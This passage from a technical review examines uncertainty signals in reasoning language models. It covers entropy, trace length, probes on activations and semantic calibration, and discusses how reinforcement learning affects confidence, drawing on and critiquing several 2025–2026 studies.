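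Across eight benchmarks, GUARD raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the rule for ending the reasoning, accuracy was 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the original model. Most of the gain therefore depended on making the model stop before it ran out of tokens, so the results provide little evidence about how well entropy locates errors.

### Length as a rival explanation

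If models write more after making a mistake, a token count may detect errors just as well as a detailed uncertainty profile. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. The lengths overlapped substantially, however, and many wrong traces were no longer than right ones.

*Trace length is a simple uncertainty signal in reasoning models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) found, according to Thoria and colleagues, that reasoning training changes the relationship between length and accuracy. Althoubi found that length can be a useful uncertainty signal without such training. On MATH-500, the average AUROC of length was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest value. Althoubi had predicted before the test that reasoning models would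 show the stronger relationship, and reports that this prediction failed.

Length also transferred worse between benchmarks than any other signal. When a rule fitted on one benchmark was applied to others, the AUROC of length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight models. Problems in one maths set vary greatly in how much work they need, so length there reflects both difficulty and failed attempts.

An uncertainty score should therefore beat length as well as chance, but few of these experiments test whether it does. Thoria and colleagues remove any text after the final answer because failed responses tend to be longer. Without this correction, the features lost much of their value for deciding which questions to resample. But the reasoning itself still varies in length, and the maximum of any signal tends to be higher over a longer trace.

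The results from early windows are harder to explain by length. A prediction from the first 300 tokens of a 2,000-token trace cannot use the trace's final length, which is not yet known. The prediction could still reflect the difficulty of the question. Comparing right and wrong traces for the same question, cut off at the same early point, would rule out both length and difficulty.

### Wrong agent runs with low entropy

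Agents complicate this further because much of the text they respond to comes from outside the model. An agent pairs a model with a harness, the software that organises its calls, runs tools and stores its history. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded token probabilities from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B on AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond and HLE-Verifiable (a set of very hard questions with checkable answers). They tested each model with harnesses and answering directly.

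Entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Some long traces with low average entropy ended in a wrong answer, both when the model answered directly and when it used the OpenCode harness. A detector that takes low or falling entropy as a sign of a correct answer would miss these errors.

The fall in uncertainty may mean only that the next words are easy to predict from the text so far. Once a tool has printed a number, the model is almost certain to repeat it, even if the tool ran the wrong calculation. A long run can also contain a lot of repeated text, which is easy to predict.

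Zhou and colleagues calculate entropy from only the rescaled probabilities of the top candidates, so truncation may partly explain some of the low values. They also do not report how well entropy separates correct runs from incorrect ones. Their examples show that confident-looking errors occur, but low entropy could still be more common in correct runs.

### Do highlighted words help people check an answer?

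Even an imperfect signal might be useful if it helped people decide which words to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) with 192 people in the United States who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using prepared responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were correct. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

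The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information, and one saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each claim. The last group saw less probable words shaded in darker red, with a slider that set how uncertain a word had to be before it was highlighted.

People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model in 73.0% of cases, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty information. Their accuracy was no higher, at 64.8% compared with 65.7%.

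With shading, agreement with the model's right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, and agreement with its wrong answers rose from 51.7% to 57.3%. The benefit of the first increase almost exactly cancelled the harm of the second. A useful warning would have lowered agreement with the wrong answers.

Shading did not significantly change how often people followed links or searched the web, but the diagram reduced both. People who saw the diagram followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the numbers in the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. Accuracy with the diagram was 64.6%, also no better than without any uncertainty information.

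The displays in the study differed in both their level of detail and how uncertainty was measured, so the study cannot separate the two effects. The shading came from word probabilities, while the other two displays used confidence figures that the model wrote out. The questions were also hard enough that checking did not always help. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

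The shading also did not show which words would have changed the answer. Some participants found that it drew their attention to words worth checking, while others called it "visual noise".

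## Do a model's activations represent answers it has not written?

A model computes its token probabilities from its activations, the internal vectors for each token at each layer. If the activations at one token already showed which answers were likely, reading them could replace many rollouts.

Researchers read activations with probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if such a simple predictor can recover a quantity, the activations probably represent it in an easily accessible form. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the quantity, so researchers test this by adding a chosen vector, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the answer changes.

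### Steering a response towards another answer

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues tried both methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the steering experiment, they picked four maths and science questions on which the most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten samples. In the main example, selling a book for 27.50 brings a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss from selling it for 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is B, a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly, but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss" and answered D, a 3% loss.

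To build a vector that pushes towards B, they sampled 500 responses ending in B and 500 ending in another answer. They averaged the activations within each set and took the difference. They repeated this at different token positions and kept the vector that best separated new responses, with an accuracy of about 80%. They then went through the original response token by token. At each point they added the vector, sampled ten continuations, and kept adding it at every new token. Their measure was

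Steering success = share ending in B with steering − share ending in B without it

Steering worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", then its success dropped almost to zero. The outcome distribution moved sharply towards D at the same token. Across the response, the correlation between steering success and the unsteered probability of B was 0.57, both on a log scale. The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64.

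Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is uncertain. However, they correlated steering success with the probability of B, which is different from uncertainty. If B already had a probability of 0.95, the model would be nearly certain, and steering could raise that probability by at most 0.05. The entropy of the outcome distribution would have been a more direct measure of uncertainty. The number of tokens also exaggerates the evidence. In the main example, both curves make one large drop at the same place, so the question provides closer to one observation than to 200.

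The result also has a simpler explanation. Once "loss" is in the text, a coherent continuation has to calculate a loss, so any push towards "profit" conflicts with the words already written. That conflict would exist even if the activations contained nothing about the alternative answer. The best vector came from near the end of the responses, where the text had probably already stated the answer, so the vector may represent the wording of a finished answer more than a choice still to be made. The experiment also had no comparison with a random vector of the same length.

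### Predicting the outcome distribution

The probing experiment tests more directly whether activations contain information about unwritten answers. It used ten algebra questions from AQuA, including the one about the book. At each token, a linear probe used Llama's activation vector to predict the outcome distribution estimated from rollouts. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rollout estimate from the probe's prediction, so a perfect prediction has a loss of 0. If the rollouts split 60/40 between two answers, predicting 37/63 gives a loss of 0.11 and predicting 30/70 gives 0.19, using natural logarithms.

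| Source of the prediction | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Llama's own activations, layer 8 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's activations on the same text, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| All probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

A probe on Llama's activations could succeed using only what the text implies. For example, after "we can calculate the loss", any competent reader would expect the answer to be a loss. Gemma was given the same text, so its activations should contain most of what the text implies, but Gemma did not generate the text and has no access to Llama's tendencies. If Llama's activations held only the meaning of the text, probes on the two models should have done about equally well. The gap between 0.11 and 0.19 is therefore the main evidence that Llama's activations contain something specific to Llama.

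In later layers, the loss stayed low for Llama and rose for Gemma. This fits how the networks work, since later layers prepare the model's own next token, and an outcome distribution averages over what follows each possible next token. But Gemma is also smaller and has shorter activation vectors, which may explain some of the gap. A larger second model, or several, would be a stronger control.

The value of 0.11 means less than it seems to, because Zur and colleagues tested the probe on held-out tokens from the same traces. Token 57 has almost the same preceding text as tokens 56 and 58, and usually almost the same outcome distribution, which stays flat for long stretches. A probe could learn the typical distribution for each stretch of a trace without learning anything that would work on another question. Copying the distribution from the nearest training token would have been a much harder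 baseline to beat than the two in the table. (The 0.85 is also somewhat arbitrary. A prediction that puts all probability on one answer has an infinite loss whenever another answer is possible, so the calculation must have used smoothing or measured the divergence in the other direction.)

Both probes benefited from this overlap, so it distorts the comparison between Llama and Gemma less. Still, ten questions and one small model are too little evidence to show how large the difference is in general. Later studies separate training and test data by question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does so because activations from the same reasoning chain are strongly correlated. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that related examples in both training and test data had inflated an earlier paper's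 results.

### Answers that probes can decode early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on new questions. They trained probes to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. Linear probes on a single token performed near chance, as one would expect if the low loss in the Llama experiment depended partly on familiar traces, though the models and targets also differ. Attention probes, which combine the activations of all tokens so far using learned weights, worked well.

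Two other methods provided a comparison for the attention probes. The first stopped the trace and forced the model to answer. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial trace and reported whether the model had indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, well before Gemini could report an answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe's and Gemini's accuracy curves differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond.

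When asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe gave option B a probability above 90% throughout. In a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed around the step in the trace that mentions a difference between Python 2 and Python 3.

These results are good evidence that activations can represent an answer before the text contains it. They don't show that the answer is fixed, because a model that can already give one answer might still switch to another. The gap between the probe and Gemini is partly due to the instructions, since Gemini was instructed to report no answer unless the trace indicated one. A capable model could often have predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice by solving the exam question itself. *Reasoning Theater* has no equivalent of the Gemma control,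 so it cannot show how much of the early signal is specific to the model that wrote the trace.

Words of doubt indicated which responses were uncertain better than they showed where the answer changed. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. But the doubts did not reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's prediction.

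In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the activations of five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models at the last token before any reasoning, to predict their eventual answers to yes-or-no questions. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for the plausibility of sports statements, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning generally improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models probably worked out more of the answer while writing on that task than on the others.

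They also ran the control missing from the Llama experiment. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the answer more often than adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length. Random vectors also changed some answers, because a badly disrupted model guesses, and guessing reverses about half of yes-or-no answers. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its new answer. But in the one reasoning model they tested, neither kind of vector changed many answers.

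### Predicting success or recognising hard questions

Predicting whether an answer will be right is a different task from predicting the answer itself, and a predictor can do well at it just by knowing which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 among runs of the same task, because those runs all get the same score.

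This may explain much of the published success of probes. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* reconstructed an earlier probe using 128 maths problems, with 256 attempts at each by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its AUROC within a problem was 0.496, and it stayed near chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. Scoring each attempt only by how often the other attempts at its problem succeeded, without using the reasoning text, gave an AUROC of 0.981 on the pooled data.

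Activations do contain some information about the individual attempt. A probe trained to separate attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Kirin found a stronger signal in Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of answers to synthetic logic questions, before the text had stated a conclusion. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a language model fine-tuned on the same tokens did about as well, so the text itself contained much of the signal. On school maths problems, there were too few data to tell whether the effect existed.

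The signal tends to strengthen near the end of the trace, as *ChainSearch* (2026) found on a synthetic search task. Stopping at that point saves less computation. For agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that stopping bad runs early is worthwhile only if the monitor's AUROC within a task reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors, including probes on activations, reached 0.50 to 0.55.

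In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (2026), Bu, Zou and colleagues score a model's answers using changes in its hidden layers during generation, without further samples. They report that this method separates right from wrong answers better than existing methods on several question-answering datasets and model sizes. Question difficulty could also account for part of that separation.

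### Transfer to new tasks

Probes transfer best between similar tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a success probe trained on school maths (GSM8K) worked almost as well on olympiad problems as a probe trained on olympiad problems, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly weaker. The attention probes in *Reasoning Theater*, trained on MMLU-Redux, were also well calibrated on GPQA Diamond, and training on 20 more questions barely helped. However, both tests have four options per question, so the probes faced the same kind of choice.

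How well probes transfer to new datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on each of three datasets and applied them unchanged to the other two. With Llama, the probes' average advantage over always predicting the more common outcome fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points. With Gemma and Qwen, the probes went from beating that rule on average to doing worse than it.

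*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* provides a harder test by applying probes to new tasks. The probes were trained on MATH-500 traces to detect when the model, if made to answer immediately, would give its final answer. They were then tested on harder maths, logic puzzles and science questions. Depending on the model and task, they detected the settled answer in 69% to 99% of the new traces, but stopped too early in up to 21%. They identified the exact step where the answer settled in at most 25%. For gpt-oss-20b, stopping when the probe detected a settled answer cut reasoning tokens by 6% on logic puzzles, 25% on AIME 2025 and 35% on GPQA Diamond. Accuracy on the logic puzzles fell from 97% to 86%. A probe can therefore work well enough on a new task to save computation but still be too imprecise to locate a fork.

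### Could probes replace resampling?

In principle, even training a probe does not require rollouts. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best prediction for a probe trained with a suitable loss on one right-or-wrong label per trace is the average success rate of continuations from states with the same activations. Many single traces would thus replace many rollouts from one point. The proof assumes unlimited data and an ideal probe, and the prediction still averages over states that differ in ways the activations do not reveal.

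They found a large gap between detecting a wrong answer and explaining it. They trained probes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and used rollouts to sort wrong traces by whether the problem was out of reach from the start, the trace could still succeed at every point tested, or it lost nearly all chance of success at a particular step. With the larger model, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 for a classifier using simple features of the text. But the probe predicted at least a 50% chance of success for 81% of the traces that had become unrecoverable partway through, compared with 47% of those that could still have succeeded.

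Finding the decisive step was harder still. These steps typically came about 70% to 75% of the way through a trace, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that guesses a late step from the trace's length alone. With the smaller model, a probe trained to locate the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes did beat it in one of two training set-ups, so the activations probably contain some information about where the step is. The labels were noisy, since they came from 4 to 16 rollouts at about every other step. With the larger model, they tested only a probe trained on rollout success rates, which did worse than the rule.

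Attempts to predict how often complete answers agree have gone somewhat better. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, ran OLMo-3-7B-Think ten times on each prompt, then trained predictors to estimate from one trace how often the other runs would give the same answer. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rates of agreement, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance.

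| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of OLMo, given the whole trace | 0.57 |
| Same architecture, trained from random weights | 0.48 |
| Unchanged OLMo activations, with a trained output network | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned copy, given only the prompt | 0.35 |
| Probability of the final answer | 0.13 |

A trained predictor was much better than the answer's own probability, and using the reasoning trace helped. However, the model's unchanged activations were no more useful than a network trained on the traces from scratch. Transfer to new datasets was also poor. When Levy and colleagues left out each of their three datasets in turn, the correlations on the omitted dataset were 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12. Further training on the omitted dataset raised these to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19, but that training requires new labels, which come from resampling.

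Probes could therefore replace some resampling for stopping a trace early or choosing which questions need more samples, provided someone has checked them on similar tasks. They cannot yet replace resampling for measuring how one token changed the outcome distribution. Resampling is also becoming more efficient. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that sharing rollouts between neighbouring tokens makes the analysis about 15 times as efficient in stable stretches, and about four times as efficient without losing accuracy at forks.

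A signal that takes little compute can still help decide where to run those rollouts. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) looks for points where the answer a model would give shifts most between steps. It measures this by forcing short answers, reading how strongly each layer supports the eventual answer, or using a learned direction in the activations. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, one of these signals matched changes in the rollout success rate better than entropy. In one AIME 2025 trace, six of the ten branch points chosen using entropy were at positions where every rollout already succeeded.

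## Why can reasoning break a model's calibration?

The next-token probabilities of base models are usually well calibrated, meaning that tokens given a probability of 0.7 come next about 70% of the time. This can make a model's answers to multiple-choice questions calibrated too, because each answer is a single letter. It may not do the same for written answers, which usually span many tokens.

Next-token calibration is averaged over every kind of token, so a model can be calibrated overall but not on the tokens that decide its answer. Suppose it makes 100 predictions with a probability of 0.7, of which 90 concern wording and 10 decide the answer. If 65 of the wording predictions and 5 of the other 10 are right, the total is 70, as calibration requires, but the model is right on only half of the tokens that decide the answer. Also, in training the model predicts each token from text that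 people wrote, but when it answers a question, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Finally, the probability of a single token isn't the probability of the answer, because the same answer could begin with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is".

### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure confidence over groups of responses instead. A function B assigns each response y to a group, normally one group per distinct answer. The probability of group k is

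π(k) = Σ p(y | x), summed over the responses y that B puts in group k

This is the outcome distribution before the first token. The leading answer is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the leading answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. The researchers estimate π by sampling, so the confidence is the self-consistency of the most common answer, meaning the fraction of samples that give it.

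The theory allows B to group responses in any way, even by their first letter. A model can be calibrated under one grouping but not another.

### No easy improvement left

Pretraining doesn't directly reward calibrated answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it can still produce them, because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss with a simple change.

Suppose that on questions where the leading answer has a probability of 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every response giving the leading answer by a constant, written e^τ, and rescale so that the total is 1. With e^τ = 0.643, the leading answer falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The relative probabilities of different wordings stay the same, so only the loss on the choice of answer changes:

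Before: −0.6 log₂ 0.7 − 0.4 log₂ 0.3 = 1.004 bits

After: −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits

The change lowers the loss by 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with τ depending on the confidence, would lower its average loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such adjustments could lower its average loss only slightly.

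The next step assumes that because pretraining lowers the loss, it should have already made any improvement that the model could easily learn. Earlier work proves a similar result for networks in general. If a small network can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments can barely improve the best network of a slightly larger size.

However, the saving is small and shrinks roughly with the square of the error. If the leading answer were right 65% of the time instead of 60%, the adjustment would save only 0.008 bits. Training might well miss a saving that small, so the argument supports rough calibration better than exact calibration.

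### Predicting the answer before writing it

The adjustment applies to whole responses, but a model generates one token at a time. To lower the probability of "King Charles", it has to change the year it writes many tokens earlier. At each step it therefore needs the probability of the leading answer given the text so far, which Nakkiran and colleagues call the intermediate confidence. This probability is one entry of the outcome distribution. The leading answer is the one that was most likely before generation started, even if another has since become more likely.

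With o(a | w) for the probability of the leading answer a after token w, the adjusted next-token distribution is

new p(w) ∝ p(w) × [1 + (e^τ − 1) × o(a | w)]

In the head-of-state example, with e^τ = 0.5, the bracket is 0.51 for "2024", which nearly always leads to Charles, and 0.99 for "2021", which rarely does. After rescaling, the probability of "2024" falls from 0.6 to 0.44 and that of "2021" rises from 0.4 to 0.56. If the two tokens were synonyms that led to the same answers, their brackets would be equal and their probabilities would not change. The correction therefore affects forking tokens, and applying it requires estimating which answers each option leads to.

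| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unused | Assumed, with proofs of weaker results |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Conjectured, though a proof shows that a small circuit could compute it from the intermediate confidences |
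| It is enough to test that ability before the first token | A simplification, on the reasoning that the start is the hardest point |

The model has to predict only its own answers, whether or not they are right. If asked for the capital of France, it can probably do this from the question alone. For a hard maths problem that takes 40 steps, it usually can't, because the steps are there to reach an answer it could not give at once. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected calibration in base models that answer directly, but saw no reason to expect it after step-by-step reasoning. They also saw no reason to expect it after training on rewards or preferences, because the proof concerns the loss used in pretraining. The theory gives conditions under which calibration should appear. It does not imply that calibration must fail elsewhere, or predict whether a failure would make the model overconfident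 or underconfident.

### More than 650 tests

The researchers tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took questions from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Using prompts with five worked examples, they had the models answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in maths only, step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, and used another language model to identify equivalent answers for factual questions and full-sentence answers. In total, they ran more than 650 evaluations. They measured calibration with a version of ECE that smooths over confidence levels instead of using bins.

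Nearly all the base models, even those with less than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. When reasoning step by step on maths, base models were underconfident, while instruction-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

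Sampling slightly distorts these measurements because the most common answer's share of a sample tends to be higher than its true probability. If ten answers each have a 10% probability, the most common one makes up about 17% of 50 samples on average. This bias makes a model look overconfident on questions with scattered answers, so it cannot explain the underconfidence in maths.

### Winning by a weak plurality

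The underconfidence arises because confidence is the probability that a single response gives the leading answer, while accuracy is measured on a vote across many responses. Suppose a model answers 100 maths problems. On 95 of them, the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and ten wrong answers have 0.04 each. On the other five, a wrong answer has 0.6 and the right one has 0.1. The confidence is therefore 0.6 on every problem. With 50 samples per problem, the leading answer almost always wins the vote, so the vote is right on 95% of the problems and the model is underconfident by 35 percentage points.

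A single response would be right 57.5% of the time, since 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575. So 0.6 is a good estimate of the chance that a fresh response is right, but not of the chance that the most common answer is right.

Mistakes in reasoning could produce this pattern. A model that can solve a problem but sometimes makes a mistake will make different mistakes on different attempts, while its successful attempts agree. By contrast, when a model half remembers a fact, a 60/40 split between two names may reflect how likely each name is to be right.

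Raising the probability of the leading answer from 0.6 to 0.95 would reduce the loss by 0.48 bits per problem, about 15 times as much as in the earlier example. But the model would have to favour, from the first step, the tokens that lead to that answer, and it cannot identify them without doing much of the work of solving the problem. On this theory, the model has not made the correction because it is hard to learn.

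### A probe for calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues also measured how well models could predict their own answers. They tested Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes with each of the three response styles. For each of these 15 combinations, they sampled 50 responses to every GSM8K question and reduced each response to its final answer. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, to produce those answers directly from the question. For step-by-step reasoning, the adapter had to match the distribution of answers that the steps would have led to, without generating the steps.

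The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real answer distribution from the adapter's prediction on 2,000 held-out questions. It equals the adapter's loss minus the model's semantic entropy. If the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits, a loss of 1.6 bits means the adapter has learned the distribution almost perfectly, while a loss of 4 bits leaves a gap of 2.5 bits.

Only the combinations with a small gap were well calibrated. The test could therefore indicate where to trust a model's agreement without an answer key. But most of the large gaps came from step-by-step reasoning, so anything else that distinguishes reasoning from direct answers would produce a similar correlation. The most informative exception was the smallest model writing full sentences, which had a large gap and poor calibration without any reasoning. All 15 points come from one model family and one set of questions,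 so the test still needs to be tried on other tasks.

### How tuning narrows the choices

Yang and colleagues call the effective number of plausible next tokens the branching factor. For a response of N tokens with a total entropy of H, in natural-log units, it is

B = exp(H / N)

If a model effectively chooses among B options at each of N tokens, it can produce Bᴺ effectively different responses. Even with B at only 1.2, a 200-token response has about 7 × 10¹⁵ effective versions, which may or may not agree on the answer.

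Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a response with random tokens to find out why the branching factor tends to fall along a response. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued, both before and after tuning, so part of the fall comes from the model conditioning on its own text. Two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had lower branching factors than ordinary tuned Llama models at every length compared, so response length alone doesn't explain the difference.

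Instruction tuning often narrows a model's output more than preference tuning does. In one series of models writing stories, instruction tuning cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference tuning cut it further only to 2.17. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, instruction tuning lowered it by 42% and preference tuning by 21%. In the 13-billion version, however, preference tuning lowered it more, by 26% compared with 15% for instruction tuning.

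Calibration follows a different pattern from branching factor. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a Mistral base model with two models tuned from it. The one with only instruction tuning remained fairly well calibrated. The other also had direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and was clearly miscalibrated. These are not the models whose branching factors Yang and colleagues measured by stage, and one model family is weak evidence. Still, there is a good reason why branching factor could fall without calibration getting worse. If a model stops using three of its four ways to write "Paris", its branching factor falls but the probability that it answers Paris stays the same. Instruction tuning also uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the theory still applies to it.

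Yang and colleagues argue that a low branching factor makes votes more stable. Model size also matters. The DeepSeek models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both had a branching factor of 1.23, but the standard deviation of their single-sample accuracy was 27.1 for the smaller model and 14.3 for the larger one.

They also report that accuracy fell when they kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of a response and resampled the rest. With unchanged settings, keeping part of a sampled response and resampling the rest gives the same distribution as sampling from the start, so accuracy cannot fall on average. The drop must have another cause, such as different sampling settings or a selection among the original responses.

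### What rewards do to the answer distribution

Training on checkable answers can make a model overconfident. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) gives the example of problems that a model cannot yet tell apart. The usual method gives answer A, which is right on 70% of them, but a subtle condition makes B right on the other 30%. The model has to use the same answer distribution for all of them.

| | A on 70% of attempts | A on every attempt |
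|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one response | 58% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 70% | 70% |
| Confidence in the most common answer | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Average loss on the right answer | 0.88 bits | infinite |

Pretraining loss favours the middle column, which is perfectly calibrated. A reward for each right response favours the last column, as in Wagner and Abend's biased-coin example. The model then never writes B, so drawing more samples will not produce it.

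Fan expresses this as an identity. Let q(a) be the probability of answer a, and a* the right answer. If we turn the Brier score round so that higher is better, and count every possible answer, it is S = 2q(a*) − Σ q(a)². Rearranging gives

q(a*) = ½ S + ½ Σ q(a)²

The left side is the accuracy of one response, which is what the reward measures. The last term is half the probability that two responses agree, whether right or wrong. If the right answer has probability 0.30, a common wrong one 0.45 and another wrong one 0.25, the Brier term is 0.1225 and the agreement term is 0.1775, which add up to 0.30. Moving probability from one wrong answer to a more common one raises the agreement term and lowers the Brier term by the same amount, so the reward does not favour a wrong answer on any one problem. The harm comes from problems that share the same weights, as in the table.

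To measure the effect, Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 150 steps with GRPO. Like DAPO, GRPO scores each attempt at a problem against other attempts at the same problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One response, temperature 1 | 38.8% | 51.4% |
| One response, temperature 0.6 | 51.5% | 55.7% |
| Most common of 16, temperature 0.6 | 68.0% | 66.8% |
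| At least one of 16 right, temperature 0.6 | 83.6% | 83.6% |

At temperature 1, training raised the accuracy of single responses by 12.6 points. Lowering the untrained model's temperature to 0.6 raised it just as much. The accuracy of the vote fell by 1.2 points, or 6 problems out of 500, which is too few to show that training made it worse. In this run, training mostly moved probability to answers that were already the most common. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) likewise finds that GRPO makes a model reliable on problems that it previously solved only occasionally.

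Such training has effects besides concentration. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) found that reinforcement learning made a small Qwen3 model better at recovering from errors planted in its reasoning, and their controls separated this gain from general concentration.

### Confidence after reinforcement learning

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The model's average confidence, taken from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. On five maths sets, average accuracy rose from 49% to 60% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248. They still conclude that overconfidence got worse, because the error in bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

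That conclusion is less secure than it looks. By the paper's own formula, this error is one part of ECE and could not be larger than it, so the calculation must have divided by something else, perhaps only the number of overconfident answers. The figure could then rise because the answers left in those bins came from harder questions. The ranking of answers did get slightly worse, with an average AUROC of 0.776 before training and 0.749 after. (The paper prints 0.796 for the first figure, but its five results average 0.776.)

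Ma and colleagues also prove that a model rewarded only for correctness would earn the highest reward by putting all its probability on one response. They claim that the reward forces this outcome, but a model that divided its probability among several correct responses would earn just as much. If every response were correct, full confidence would be justified, so overconfidence requires something else, such as problems that the model cannot tell apart.

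Other comparisons also show that raising accuracy does not fix calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), instruction-style tuning on labelled answers cut ECE to about 7% on commonsense questions and 4% on content moderation, while models trained with GRPO still gave most answers a confidence near 1. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO raised the probability that a Llama model gave its own responses and narrowed the average difference in probability between right and wrong ones. The paper calls this miscalibration, but the narrower difference relates to discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It need not worsen the ranking of answers if the scores also vary less.

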